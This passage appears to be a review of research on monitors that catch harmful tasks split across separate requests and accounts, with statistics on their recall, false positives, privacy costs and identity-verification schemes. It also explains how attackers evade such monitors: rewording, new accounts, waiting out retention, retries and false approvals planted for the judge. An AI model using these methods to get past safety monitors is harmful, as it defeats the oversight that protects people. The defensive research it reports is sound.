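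Memory is a tighter limit. One processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could store about 6 million requests, which a server working at full speed would receive in about an hour. At 7 million, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds. TwinGate therefore merges similar old requests into a single entry. In a test against an attacker who waits as long as possible between sub-requests, this reduced accuracy only slightly when the store could hold a quarter of all the requests. Accuracy began to fall noticeably at 15% and dropped sharply at 10%. For a server at full speed, a quarter of one day's requests would still be about 37 million entries.

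Attackers who knew how TwinGate worked did somewhat better. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without the defence and 9% with it. Its success rate against TwinGate rose to 16% when it reworded every request and to 18% when it could use TwinGate's internal weights to design its requests. But this attacker made many failed attempts, and each one added an entry to the store that made the next request easier to recognise. Someone who prepared a few requests in advance and sent each one once would add fewer entries, so their chance of success may be closer to the 24% of tasks that TwinGate missed in the main test.

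### Finding related requests and then judging them

TwinGate blocks a request as soon as it finds a match. Liao and colleagues separate the search from the judgement, so a language model can reject a bad match. Their encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, which has only 22 million parameters, retrieves the past requests that seem most likely to serve the same purpose as the new one. An ordinary instruction-following model then reads them together, infers the most likely task and labels it harmful or harmless.

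The researchers used DecomposedHarm's split tasks and rewrote the test requests so that the encoder couldn't rely on familiar wording. On average, IntentAlign-MiniLM's top ten results for a request included 65% of the other parts of the same task. Qwen3-Embedding, a general-purpose encoder more than 25 times its size, retrieved 59%, and the model the researchers had started from retrieved 53%.

More context helped the judge. The table gives the results for three judges that read the new request along with one or five of the retrieved requests. In the last column, the researchers gave the judge five parts that really did belong to the same task:

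| Judge | Recall with one retrieved request | Recall with five | Precision with five | Recall with five true parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 77% | 91% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 59% | 95% | 62% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters more than the size of the judge, and the largest judge missed more harmful tasks than any other. But the last column suggests that better retrieval could add only a few more points. Even when given five true parts of a task, the best judge missed more than a fifth of the harmful tasks.

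The precision figures would be much lower on a real service, where harmful requests are rare. Assuming half of the test requests were harmful, Llama's results imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, if one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of Llama's flags would be correct.

The search also became less reliable when the store contained lookalikes. Liao and colleagues hid the parts of the test tasks among 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. IntentAlign-MiniLM's top result belonged to the right task 96% of the time. This fell to 91% when they added the parts of 24 other tasks, and to 77% when they added, for each test request, five requests with a similar meaning but a different purpose.

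The distractions reduced retrieval accuracy most for harmful tasks. With both kinds present, the five encoders ranked a true match first for 88% to 96% of the harmless requests but only 51% to 62% of the harmful ones. A large volume of unrelated traffic caused much less trouble than a few close lookalikes, and matched benign requests would be close lookalikes. The WildChat test measured only retrieval, so it does not show how many of the wrong matches the judge would have rejected. Liao and colleagues warn that the system could block harmless users by combining unrelated requests into something that looks harmful. They present it as a way to select cases for further review, not as a complete defence.

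### A monitor that runs on live traffic

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) tested a monitor that follows coding agents across many accounts. It runs an ordinary safety monitor on every request and consults a more careful judge only when enough suspicion has built up across related requests. Davis Brown also led the 2025 study of the per-account buffer.

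For the test, the researchers first needed an attack that still worked when spread over separate agents. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided a computer-security exercise into narrow tasks and described them as ordinary engineering. Agents running GPT-5.2 carried out the tasks, each without any record of the others. On a set of hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and 37% to 40% with these agents. In a preliminary test, a standard monitor caught almost every exercise split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate agents.

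The new monitor processes each request in four stages:

1. **Scoring.** A standard monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request and its current conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Clustering.** An encoder turns the same text into a vector. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of related conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
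3. **Accumulation.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
4. **Escalation.** If the new request is fairly suspicious itself, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a judge reads the new conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose a service refuses outright any request that scores above 0.8, and calls in the judge when the three highest scores in a cluster add up to more than 1. The robot builder's questions score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so the service wouldn't refuse any of them outright. But the scores add up to 1.1, so the judge would read all three questions, even if they came from three accounts.

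That happens only if the questions end up in related clusters. TwinGate and IntentAlign-MiniLM learn to match requests by purpose, but the researchers ran most of their experiments with a commercial general-purpose encoder. They rely on the parts of an attack sharing subtle features that come from their common goal. This is plausible when agents all work on the same computer system and mention the same files, but less plausible for three short questions about batteries, torque and sensors.

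Clustering also makes the monitor fast enough for live use. Comparing a new request with every stored conversation takes longer as the history grows, while comparing it with the cluster centres takes time in proportion to the number of clusters, which is much smaller. If there are M clusters and each vector has d numbers, the comparison and the sorting that follows take time of the order of dM + M log M. The judge is the slowest part, but few requests reach it. For about 99% of requests, the added delay was negligible compared with a standard monitor. The remaining 1% or so took longer, mainly because they waited for the judge.

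The researchers tested 50 attacks, which they mixed with harmless conversations from coding agents and web assistants. They repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. An attack, or campaign, counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The table compares the two monitors at several settings:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
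|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false-positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard one caught 55%. With 50 campaigns, the difference is about five. When both caught 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor refused something in fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard one. It also caught campaigns about 30% earlier by the researchers' measure, though such results depend on how one measures timing.

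At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would still refuse something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in the researchers' example, which are mixed with 272 harmful ones. If those 272 make up all 50 campaigns, the monitor would catch about 33 campaigns and disrupt about 12 harmless conversations for each one. On a real service, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. At one in 10,000, a monitor with the same rates would disrupt about 40,000 harmless conversations to catch the same 33 campaigns. The rates might also get worse, because the monitor's advantage over a standard one narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

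It is hard to predict from this test how the monitor would treat security professionals. The researchers used legal training exercises as stand-ins for attacks and told the monitor to treat them as forbidden. The harmless conversations came mostly from general software and web tasks. Someone who tests a company's defences for a living would send requests much more like the attacker's, and could be refused far more often than 1.47% of the time.

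### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user identities. They could see how suspicious the monitor rated each request and which cluster it placed the request in, information an outsider would not normally have.

The trials exposed two weaknesses. First, superficial changes in names and vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence to trigger the judge promptly. The researchers responded by having the monitor consider a group of related clusters for each request. Second, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and kept raising suspicion about whatever came next, causing many false positives. The final version removes duplicates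 and gives the judge only the most suspicious conversations.

These weaknesses are hard to fix together. A monitor that draws on more clusters is better at reassembling a scattered attack, but it is also more likely to flag harmless users because of strangers' conversations. Discarding ambiguous conversations sooner would reduce these false positives, but attackers could then evade the monitor more easily by waiting between requests.

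Some attackers tried to mislead the judge by writing false approvals into their conversations. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which the attacker split a task within one conversation.

The researchers were surprised that the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tend to try many variants, often from different accounts, and the clusters grouped these variants. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

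An attacker who sends only a few well-prepared requests would leave much less evidence in the clusters. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

### The privacy cost of stored histories

All the monitors that look beyond one conversation need a record of what people have asked. Their records differ in what they contain and whom they cover:

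| Monitor | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| The 2025 buffer by Brown and colleagues | Up to 30 prompts from each account, chosen because they look most suspicious |
| *TwinGate* | Two vectors and a decision for each request, with no account information |
| The retriever by Liao and colleagues | A searchable store of past requests from many users |
| The online monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Clusters of conversations from all accounts, with the suspicious ones available to a judge |

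The buffer stores the least text, but that text may be unusually sensitive. The 30 prompts that a safety classifier rates most alarming could include questions about an illness, a drug problem or a crime against the user. TwinGate removes one risk because it does not need the sender's identity. But its vectors still represent the meaning of each request, and a request can identify its sender if it contains a name or describes an unusual situation.

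Liao and colleagues write that a provider would have to solve problems including consent, retention, access control and auditing before using their system. They note that companies already store chat histories so that their assistants can remember users' preferences. But a user who agreed to that has not necessarily agreed to let the provider compare their conversations with those of strangers.

Joining histories from different accounts affects people who have done nothing suspicious. If the robot builder asks about torque, the system may retrieve the cyclist's question about batteries and give both to a judge without the cyclist knowing. If the judge then refuses one of the cyclist's requests, the provider could not fully explain why without revealing what somebody else had asked. This would also make the refusal difficult to appeal, and these monitors make enough mistakes that users would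 need a way to appeal.

Deleting records sooner reduces these risks but weakens the defence. Sun, Li and colleagues say that keeping every request indefinitely would violate privacy principles and exhaust storage. They merge similar requests to reduce the number of entries, but this works partly by remembering recurring patterns for longer. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, an attacker who waits 31 days between sub-requests leaves the monitor no earlier ones to link. A longer limit would catch more patient attackers, but it would also keep every other user's requests for longer.

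Stricter identity checks would make it easier to connect an attacker's accounts, and might let a provider search only one person's history. But users would have to hand over documents or payment details. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce access as well as privacy, since some legitimate users cannot provide the documents or do not want to.

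## What a monitor can achieve when accounts cannot be linked

Monitors that search across accounts rely on the assumption that related requests probably come from the same person. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues studied how well any monitor can do when an attacker uses accounts that the service cannot link. They proved limits for an ideal monitor and then tested ten policies, some adapted from the monitors in earlier trials.

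### Who sends the requests and who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through an account, timing, network routing or other records. An access coalition is a party that can put all the answers it receives in one place. A robot builder with three unconnected accounts is one coalition whose requests fall into three linkable groups. A family that shares an account is one linkable group, but the daughter who asks about batteries and the father who asks about winches are separate coalitions if they never combine their answers.

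An attack succeeds when one coalition has received every answer the task requires, but the service can observe only the groups of accounts it can link. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account misses the robot builder, whose requests appear to come from three harmless users. Pooling everyone's requests can cause false alarms, because three unrelated users may together have asked for everything needed to build the robot.

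The attacker in this model can reword requests, add unrelated ones, open a new account for each question and try again after a block. The monitor has every past and present request and an exact record of which ones the service can link. It must allow or block each request before the user receives any of the answer.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose three new accounts ask the questions about a battery, motor torque and a distance sensor. In one case, the robot builder opened all three accounts and will combine the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to a cyclist, a winch repairer and a hobbyist who have never met. The wording, timing and account records are the same in both cases.

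A monitor that receives the same input in both worlds must make the same decisions, or make them with the same probabilities if it uses chance. If it allows all three questions, the builder gets the robot in the first world and nobody does in the second. Sun and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every monitor that sees only the service's own records, however much computing power it has. A provider therefore cannot use those records alone to calculate how often attacks succeed.

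The proof does not show how often real traffic is this ambiguous. An attacker might reuse a payment card or open three accounts within a minute, and in the model, the monitor can use any such clue in the service's records. The two worlds are indistinguishable only when the attacker has left no such clues.

Reading the answers does not help, because they depend on the requests and not on what users do with the answers later. The explanation of torque, a guard model's score for it, the model's internal activations and any summary of the conversation are therefore the same in both worlds. Retraining the monitor on the traffic would also produce the same monitor in both worlds, if the training used the same random choices.

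An output filter can still remove detail from an answer, but this makes the answer less useful to the winch repairer as well as to the attacker. Only evidence from outside the exchange, such as a shared file where agents combine all the parts, can show which of them sent the request.

### The limit with one attempt

To find out how much this ambiguity limits a monitor, Sun and colleagues consider an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request provides. No real monitor with the same records can do better. They assume that attack and benign requests are exchangeable. For each piece of a task, the service receives one request from the attacker and several matched benign requests, and nothing the monitor can observe makes any of them more likely to be the attacker's.

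The monitor can stop a task by withholding any one piece. Suppose 40 ordinary users ask about the battery, 25 about torque and 10 about the sensor. Blocking every sensor question stops the robot and turns away 10 ordinary users, the fewest of the three options. If the monitor did this on a random half of occasions, it would turn away five on average, and the attack would succeed half the time.

With one attempt per piece, the general limit is

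minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the expected number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every protected task, which is the sum of the matched benign requests for each task's least requested piece. In the robot example D is 10, so a provider willing to block two benign requests on average could not reduce attack success below 80%.

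In the researchers' main dataset, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests, or 17.5%. If the provider may block only 1% of the 11,393, B is about 114 and the minimum attack success is about 94%. This minimum applies to the task the monitor protects least well, so the average over tasks can be lower.

The formula also shows that defence is easy when a task includes a piece that no ordinary user asks for, because the monitor can always block that piece without affecting benign users. A provider can therefore stop a task that needs something very specialised with less disruption to benign users than one made entirely of common requests. The calculation assumes that no two tasks share a piece. When the researchers let tasks share 80% of their pieces, the burden on benign users from stopping every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%, because one block could stop several tasks.

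### When benign users are recognisable

Account history can break the assumption that requests are exchangeable. Suppose a cycling club asks about batteries every week from the same account, while the robot builder uses a new account for each question. The monitor could block the first battery question from any unfamiliar account and allow later ones from that account. The club would lose only one answer, but the builder would never get one because each question would be the first from its account.

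Sun and colleagues calculated what share of benign requests a monitor would have to block to stop every one-attempt attack, under two extreme arrangements of the same requests. When all the requests for a piece came from one stable group, the monitor had to block about 0.8% of the benign requests, or one for each of the dataset's 91 tasks. When every benign user had a new account, it had to block 17.5%.

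The researchers also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes. With 1% of benign requests blocked, the median attack success rate was 80.2%, and the middle 90% of arrangements ranged from 36% to 91%. The arrangements are constructed, and public data do not show which accounts belong together on a real service, so the median does not estimate any provider's risk.

### What retries change

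If the attacker can try each piece up to R times, the limit becomes

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − β/(d(R − (R − 1)β))).

Here β is the share of benign requests that the monitor blocks, including the repeat requests that blocked users send. The quantity d is the equivalent of D as a proportion, that is, the share of benign users' jobs that the monitor would have to block to stop every task. With β = 0.01 and d = 0.0506, the value for the median arrangement, one attempt gives 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or 80.2%. With two attempts, the denominator is 0.0506 × 1.99, or about 0.1007, and the result is 90.1%. The table adds the arrangement with stable groups, where d is about 0.008:

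| Attempts per piece | Median arrangement | Stable benign groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 37.1% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 92.1% |

Attack success rises because the monitor has to block the same piece at every attempt. The hobbyist also tries again after a block, so protecting the sensor answer now takes several blocked requests per hobbyist, and a fixed budget runs out sooner.

This increase depends on how the provider counts false blocks. If it limits the share of users who never get an answer, rather than the share of requests blocked, the minimum stays at 80.2% for any number of attempts. In the example with sixteen attempts, only 0.063% of benign jobs end without an answer. A provider concerned mainly with such users could block more requests than the 1% cap allows, though sixteen refusals in a row would still frustrate a hobbyist.

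Retries also give the attacker information. The attacker finds out which wording and which kind of account get through, but the monitor never finds out whether a block stopped an attack or an ordinary user. If the best approach for piece i gets through with probability rᵢ, and attempts are independent, the attacker obtains all the pieces with probability

V = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᴿ].

If three pieces each get through 40% of the time, the chance that all three get through is 6.4% with one attempt per piece and 78% with five. In simulations, an attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which of several options works best, had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

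The formula assumes that the monitor is in the same clean state at the start of every attempt. This assumption may not hold if the monitor stores blocked requests. In TwinGate's own trial, allowing more attempts hardly helped attackers, because failed attempts made later ones easier to recognise.

### Building the test tasks

Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised computer-security goal. They ran the code only in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks to develop their procedure, and two commercial models refused all of the other 491 when asked directly. The attacker was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed. It split each task into requests for separate pieces of code, which a commercial service answered one at a time.

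The researchers kept a task only if the attacker's model could not complete it alone, every piece passed its tests, and the assembled program worked. This left 262 tasks.

The researchers used language models to rewrite the attacker's requests for harmless settings, with different organisations, languages and tones. A rewritten request counted as matched only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. For 91 tasks, they found at least ten matched requests for every piece. These tasks have 365 pieces and 11,393 matched requests in total. The researchers used another 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from the WildChat collection, to measure how often the monitors blocked unrelated users.

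The matched requests are equivalent in content, but no real user wrote them. They are also unusually long, with a median of 6,362 characters, while the cyclist's question would fit on one line. All the tasks come from one subject. The dataset can therefore measure what happens when benign users want the same pieces as an attacker, but not how many real users want them.

The researchers also rotated the attacker's role. In each of 64 rounds, they counted a different request for each piece as the attacker's, without changing any text, account or order, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising the attacker's writing style. But the rotation makes the exchangeability assumption true within the test, so the results cannot show whether it holds on a live service.

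### Ten policies under two caps

A policy was admissible if it blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The ten policies included one with no defence and one with perfect knowledge of what each request provides. The researchers set the thresholds on separate tasks and then tested the policies on 21 tasks, allowing the attacker one attempt per piece:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
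|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.61% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| Adaptation of TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% |
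| Neutral fact list, then a judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching to a list of known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of each request | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

The best admissible policy, the judge with a running summary, let 97.64% of attacks succeed. It blocked 0.65% of the attacker's requests and 0.64% of the matched benign ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Three of the other practical policies let fewer attacks succeed but blocked too many matched benign requests.

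The policy with perfect knowledge kept a record of every piece the service had released to anyone, and blocked any request that would complete a protected task. This stopped every attack, but it denied 22.34% of the 2,167 matched benign requests in that part of the test. Denying about 17% would have been enough if the policy had had information about later requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no benign requests but also stopped no attacks, because every attack request came from a new account. A monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers could have stopped every attack without blocking any benign requests.

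On 23 tasks from families new to the defences, every admissible policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The judge with a running summary reduced attack success to 2.54%, but its threshold transferred badly, and it blocked 64.73% of matched requests. When the researchers chose thresholds with hindsight on these tasks, the lowest attack success rate was 96.29% at the 1% cap and 60.25% at a 10% cap.

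Defence was easier when few benign users wanted the same pieces. With one matched benign request for each attack request, the summary judge limited attack success to 39.77% within both caps, but success rose to 84.16% when the attacker could make five attempts. In another test that favoured the defences by letting them learn a useful clue, matching to known pieces stopped every one-attempt attack, but allowing one retry raised the attacker's success to 98.88%.

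The 1% cap on matched requests is a choice, and another provider might choose differently. In one of the researchers' simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of benign traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would affect about one benign request in 6,500, which a provider might accept to prevent a very serious harm. The provider would still have to know every protected task and recognise each piece perfectly, and the refusals would repeatedly affect people in the same few lines of work.

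### A template that only the benign requests shared

All 11,393 matched benign requests began with the same 162 characters, left over from how the researchers generated them. The attacker's original requests lacked this opening, so a monitor could tell the two apart without analysing what they asked for. The word-pattern classifier did so with an AUC of 0.9999. After the researchers deleted the shared background text, its AUC fell to 0.49, and all eight realisable defences scored between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance.

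Rotating the attacker's role kept this template from making the defences look effective in the main comparison, but it did not fix another problem the template caused. Four of the policies used a judge that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 benign requests in the test set, those characters contained only background text and none of the question. All four policies also used a model with 2 billion parameters, because a larger one would have cost too much to run. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a capable judge would perform if it read the whole request.

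The adaptation of TwinGate had a similar handicap, since it read only 64 tokens of requests that typically had more than 1,300. Repairing its input raised its AUC for distinguishing relevant requests from unrelated traffic from 0.47 to 0.78, but it still blocked nothing within the caps. Nearly all the requests had almost the maximum similarity score, which left no useful threshold.

These defects affect the comparison of practical monitors much more than they affect the main argument. The theorems do not depend on the template, and the policy with perfect knowledge did not need to read the text.

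### Why earlier monitors did better

TwinGate caught more than 76% of split tasks in its original trial while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also found that their clustering monitor outperformed a standard one. The new results do not contradict these findings, because the tests differ in several ways.

The most important difference is that neither earlier trial chose its harmless requests to match the attacker's, so monitors could block the attacker's pieces while blocking few harmless requests. This corresponds to a small D in the one-attempt formula. In the new test, practical monitors also distinguished relevant requests from unrelated traffic well, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 for five of the eight scores. They had difficulty telling one person's request from another's when both wanted the same piece.

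Some earlier monitors also had better evidence about which requests belonged together, either because they read a whole conversation or because the attacker's agents all worked on the same computer exercise. The adapted clustering monitor in the new test received only requests and used a weaker judge than the original.

The studies also differ in how they treat a blocked request. In both earlier trials, blocking any part of an attack counted as catching it. Sun and colleagues let the attacker reword the blocked part and send it from another account. TwinGate's trial included persistent attackers, but it lacked a supply of matched benign users whom its growing memory might also block.

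Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both TwinGate and the new study, so the researchers probably did not set out to discredit a rival's system, but the less favourable result is not an independent replication either. An outside group could test both versions on traffic with real matched requests and the full text available.

### Ways to make accounts easier to link

Sun and colleagues suggest several ways around the limits they describe but did not test them. Identity checks could make linkable groups match real people more closely. Payment requirements and rate limits could make it harder to open new accounts and retry requests. Restricted tools and scoped authorisation, which permits only specified kinds of work, could limit what users can obtain and what they can do with the answers.

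Large supplies of hard-to-link accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts to get around the company's restrictions. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026), and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. The customers wanted large volumes of answers for training their own models, not the parts of a split task. Anthropic was able to count the accounts, so a provider can sometimes link them, but someone who needs only a few answers would leave much less evidence for doing so.

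Charging for accounts would probably deter casual attackers more than determined ones. With no defense in place, an attack on the unfamiliar tasks took 3.45 requests on average, each from a new account. At $20 per account, the attack would cost about $69 per task. A rate limit has little effect if the attacker can escape it by opening another account. Even a perfectly enforced limit of one attempt would only restore the one-attempt bound, which is 80.2% in the median arrangement.

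AI companies have begun to check identities more strictly. OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to tie each developer to one client organisation, which would make accounts easier to link. But an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations and not their individual users, so several people could still share one verified identity.

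In February 2026, OpenAI launched a programme for security professionals with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. Anthropic runs a similar scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target for a decision |
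|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Several of Anthropic's rules make it harder for strangers to use the model through a verified account. Administrators assign access to particular workspaces or roles, and in the two higher tiers they can add only members of the team named in the application. An approved company needs separate permission to use the model for its customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those customers prompt the model themselves.

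### What verification costs legitimate users

The need for these programmes is evidence that safeguards turn away legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can block defensive work. In its test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, the first tier of verified access. A professional with only that tier would therefore have received almost no help with these requests. A specialised model available through the second tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Permission alone explains little of the increase, because OpenAI also trained that model to refuse less.

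An individual applying to OpenAI's programme must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Under OpenAI's rules, applicants must also be at least 18, and approval is not automatic. According to OpenAI's support guide, they also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and the programme is not available in every region. These requirements make it harder to steal or share an approved account, but they exclude some people for reasons unrelated to how they would use the model.

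Mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In one case, a technical problem in OpenAI's process led it to remove access from some approved users, who then had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

Anthropic's programme has similar drawbacks. An individual researcher cannot apply for the two higher tiers. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data, which reduces their privacy. Both companies also warn that approved users may still have requests refused.

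Neither company reports how many legitimate applicants it rejected or how many split attacks its programme stopped. The programmes are therefore better evidence of how burdensome verification is than of how well it protects against these attacks.

Verification also covers the wrong requests. It gives professionals access to work that the ordinary service blocks, but a decomposition attack uses requests that the ordinary service allows, so the robot builder would never need to apply. To prevent this, a provider would have to verify everyone who asks about batteries, torque or sensors, including the cyclist, or withhold those answers from unverified users. Even then, the builder could send each question to a different company, and none of them could link the three without access to the others' records.

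## How the choice of test changes the result

TwinGate did far better in its original trial than an adaptation of it did in the test with unlinkable accounts, partly because the two tests used different harmless traffic. Results can depend just as much on how common attacks are in the test, when an alarm counts as a success, and whether the attacker needed the guarded model at all.

### Which harmless cases the test includes

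In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks and the rest were ordinary harmless ones, 11.7% of its alerts would be correct. If the rest were the harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, 3.9% would be correct.

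The result also depends on how many benign users want the same pieces as the attacker. The defences that Sun and colleagues tested worked better when there were fewer such users.

A test is too easy if its harmless cases differ from the attacks in some irrelevant way, as the benign requests with a shared opening did in that study. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar flaw in AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. A simple classifier that counted words reached an AUC of 0.999 on it. One of many clues was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacks. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.52 and flagged nothing.

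Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, included several kinds of harmless run in their benchmark. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts consist of:

- 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless tasks of the same form;
- another 582 harmful runs, with harmless requests mixed in among the sub-requests;
- 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful run up to some point and then have the agent refuse;
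- 2,828 runs with planted instructions, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947.

A monitor's false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless runs it is tested on. Pramod and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs. In one set of twins, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. A monitor that judged the agent's latest action in light of the full record flagged 47% of these twins. Another monitor, which judged the overall purpose of the conversation, flagged 95% and often treated the refusal as evidence of a harmful purpose.

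Calling all these flags false alarms is debatable, because the user sent most of a harmful sequence and a provider might want to know that. But the agent was about to stop by itself, so the flags prevented nothing and used up reviewers' time.

The runs with planted instructions are a harder test for a different reason. The harmless runs also contain the planted text, so a monitor cannot succeed just by noticing it. The monitor that judged the conversation's purpose had an AUC of 0.52 on these runs. Abbasi and colleagues also used AgentDojo sessions, but their harmless sessions contained no planted text, and a word-counting classifier trained on the AgentDojo sessions scored 0.996. The detectors differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a high score can come from the choice of harmless cases.

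### How rare attacks are

Suppose a service has a million accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 attackers and 9,999 ordinary users, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. In a test with 100 attackers and 100 ordinary users, the same monitor would flag 90 attackers and one ordinary user, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. Its AUC would be the same in both settings because AUC does not depend on how common attacks are.

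A test doesn't need a million accounts to take this into account. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, calculates precision at a chosen attack rate π from the recall r and the false-positive rate f:

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

With one attacker in 10,000 accounts and 90% recall, f would have to fall to about 0.009% before half of the flags were correct.

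Published tests are usually far from these conditions. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. Their own detector had an AUC of 0.88, and about 80% of its alerts were correct in a test where about half of the sessions were attacks. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

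In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used a test set in which 8.1% of runs were harmful, a rate they describe as realistic. At that rate, the monitor in the million-account example would have a precision of 89%, compared with 0.9% at one attacker in 10,000.

Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false positive rate capped at 10%, rather than precision. This makes their monitors comparable, but 10% is high for a live service. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor that judged the latest action with the full record would raise about 1,060 false alarms for each attack it caught. At a stricter cap of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave too many harmless runs the highest possible score.

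Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers another check. In the million-account example, a second monitor with the same error rates would reduce the 10,089 flagged accounts to about 181, of which 81 would belong to attackers. That assumes the two monitors' errors are independent. If the second monitor uses the same evidence, it may well flag the same ordinary users as the first.

### When the alarm comes

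Recall counts an alarm at any point in an attack. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. Their interval metric gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside this window:

credit = 1 if E ≤ t\* ≤ X, and 0 otherwise.

Here t\* is the first flagged message, E is the first harmful commitment, and X is the execution of the goal. Timed recall is the average over all harmful runs.

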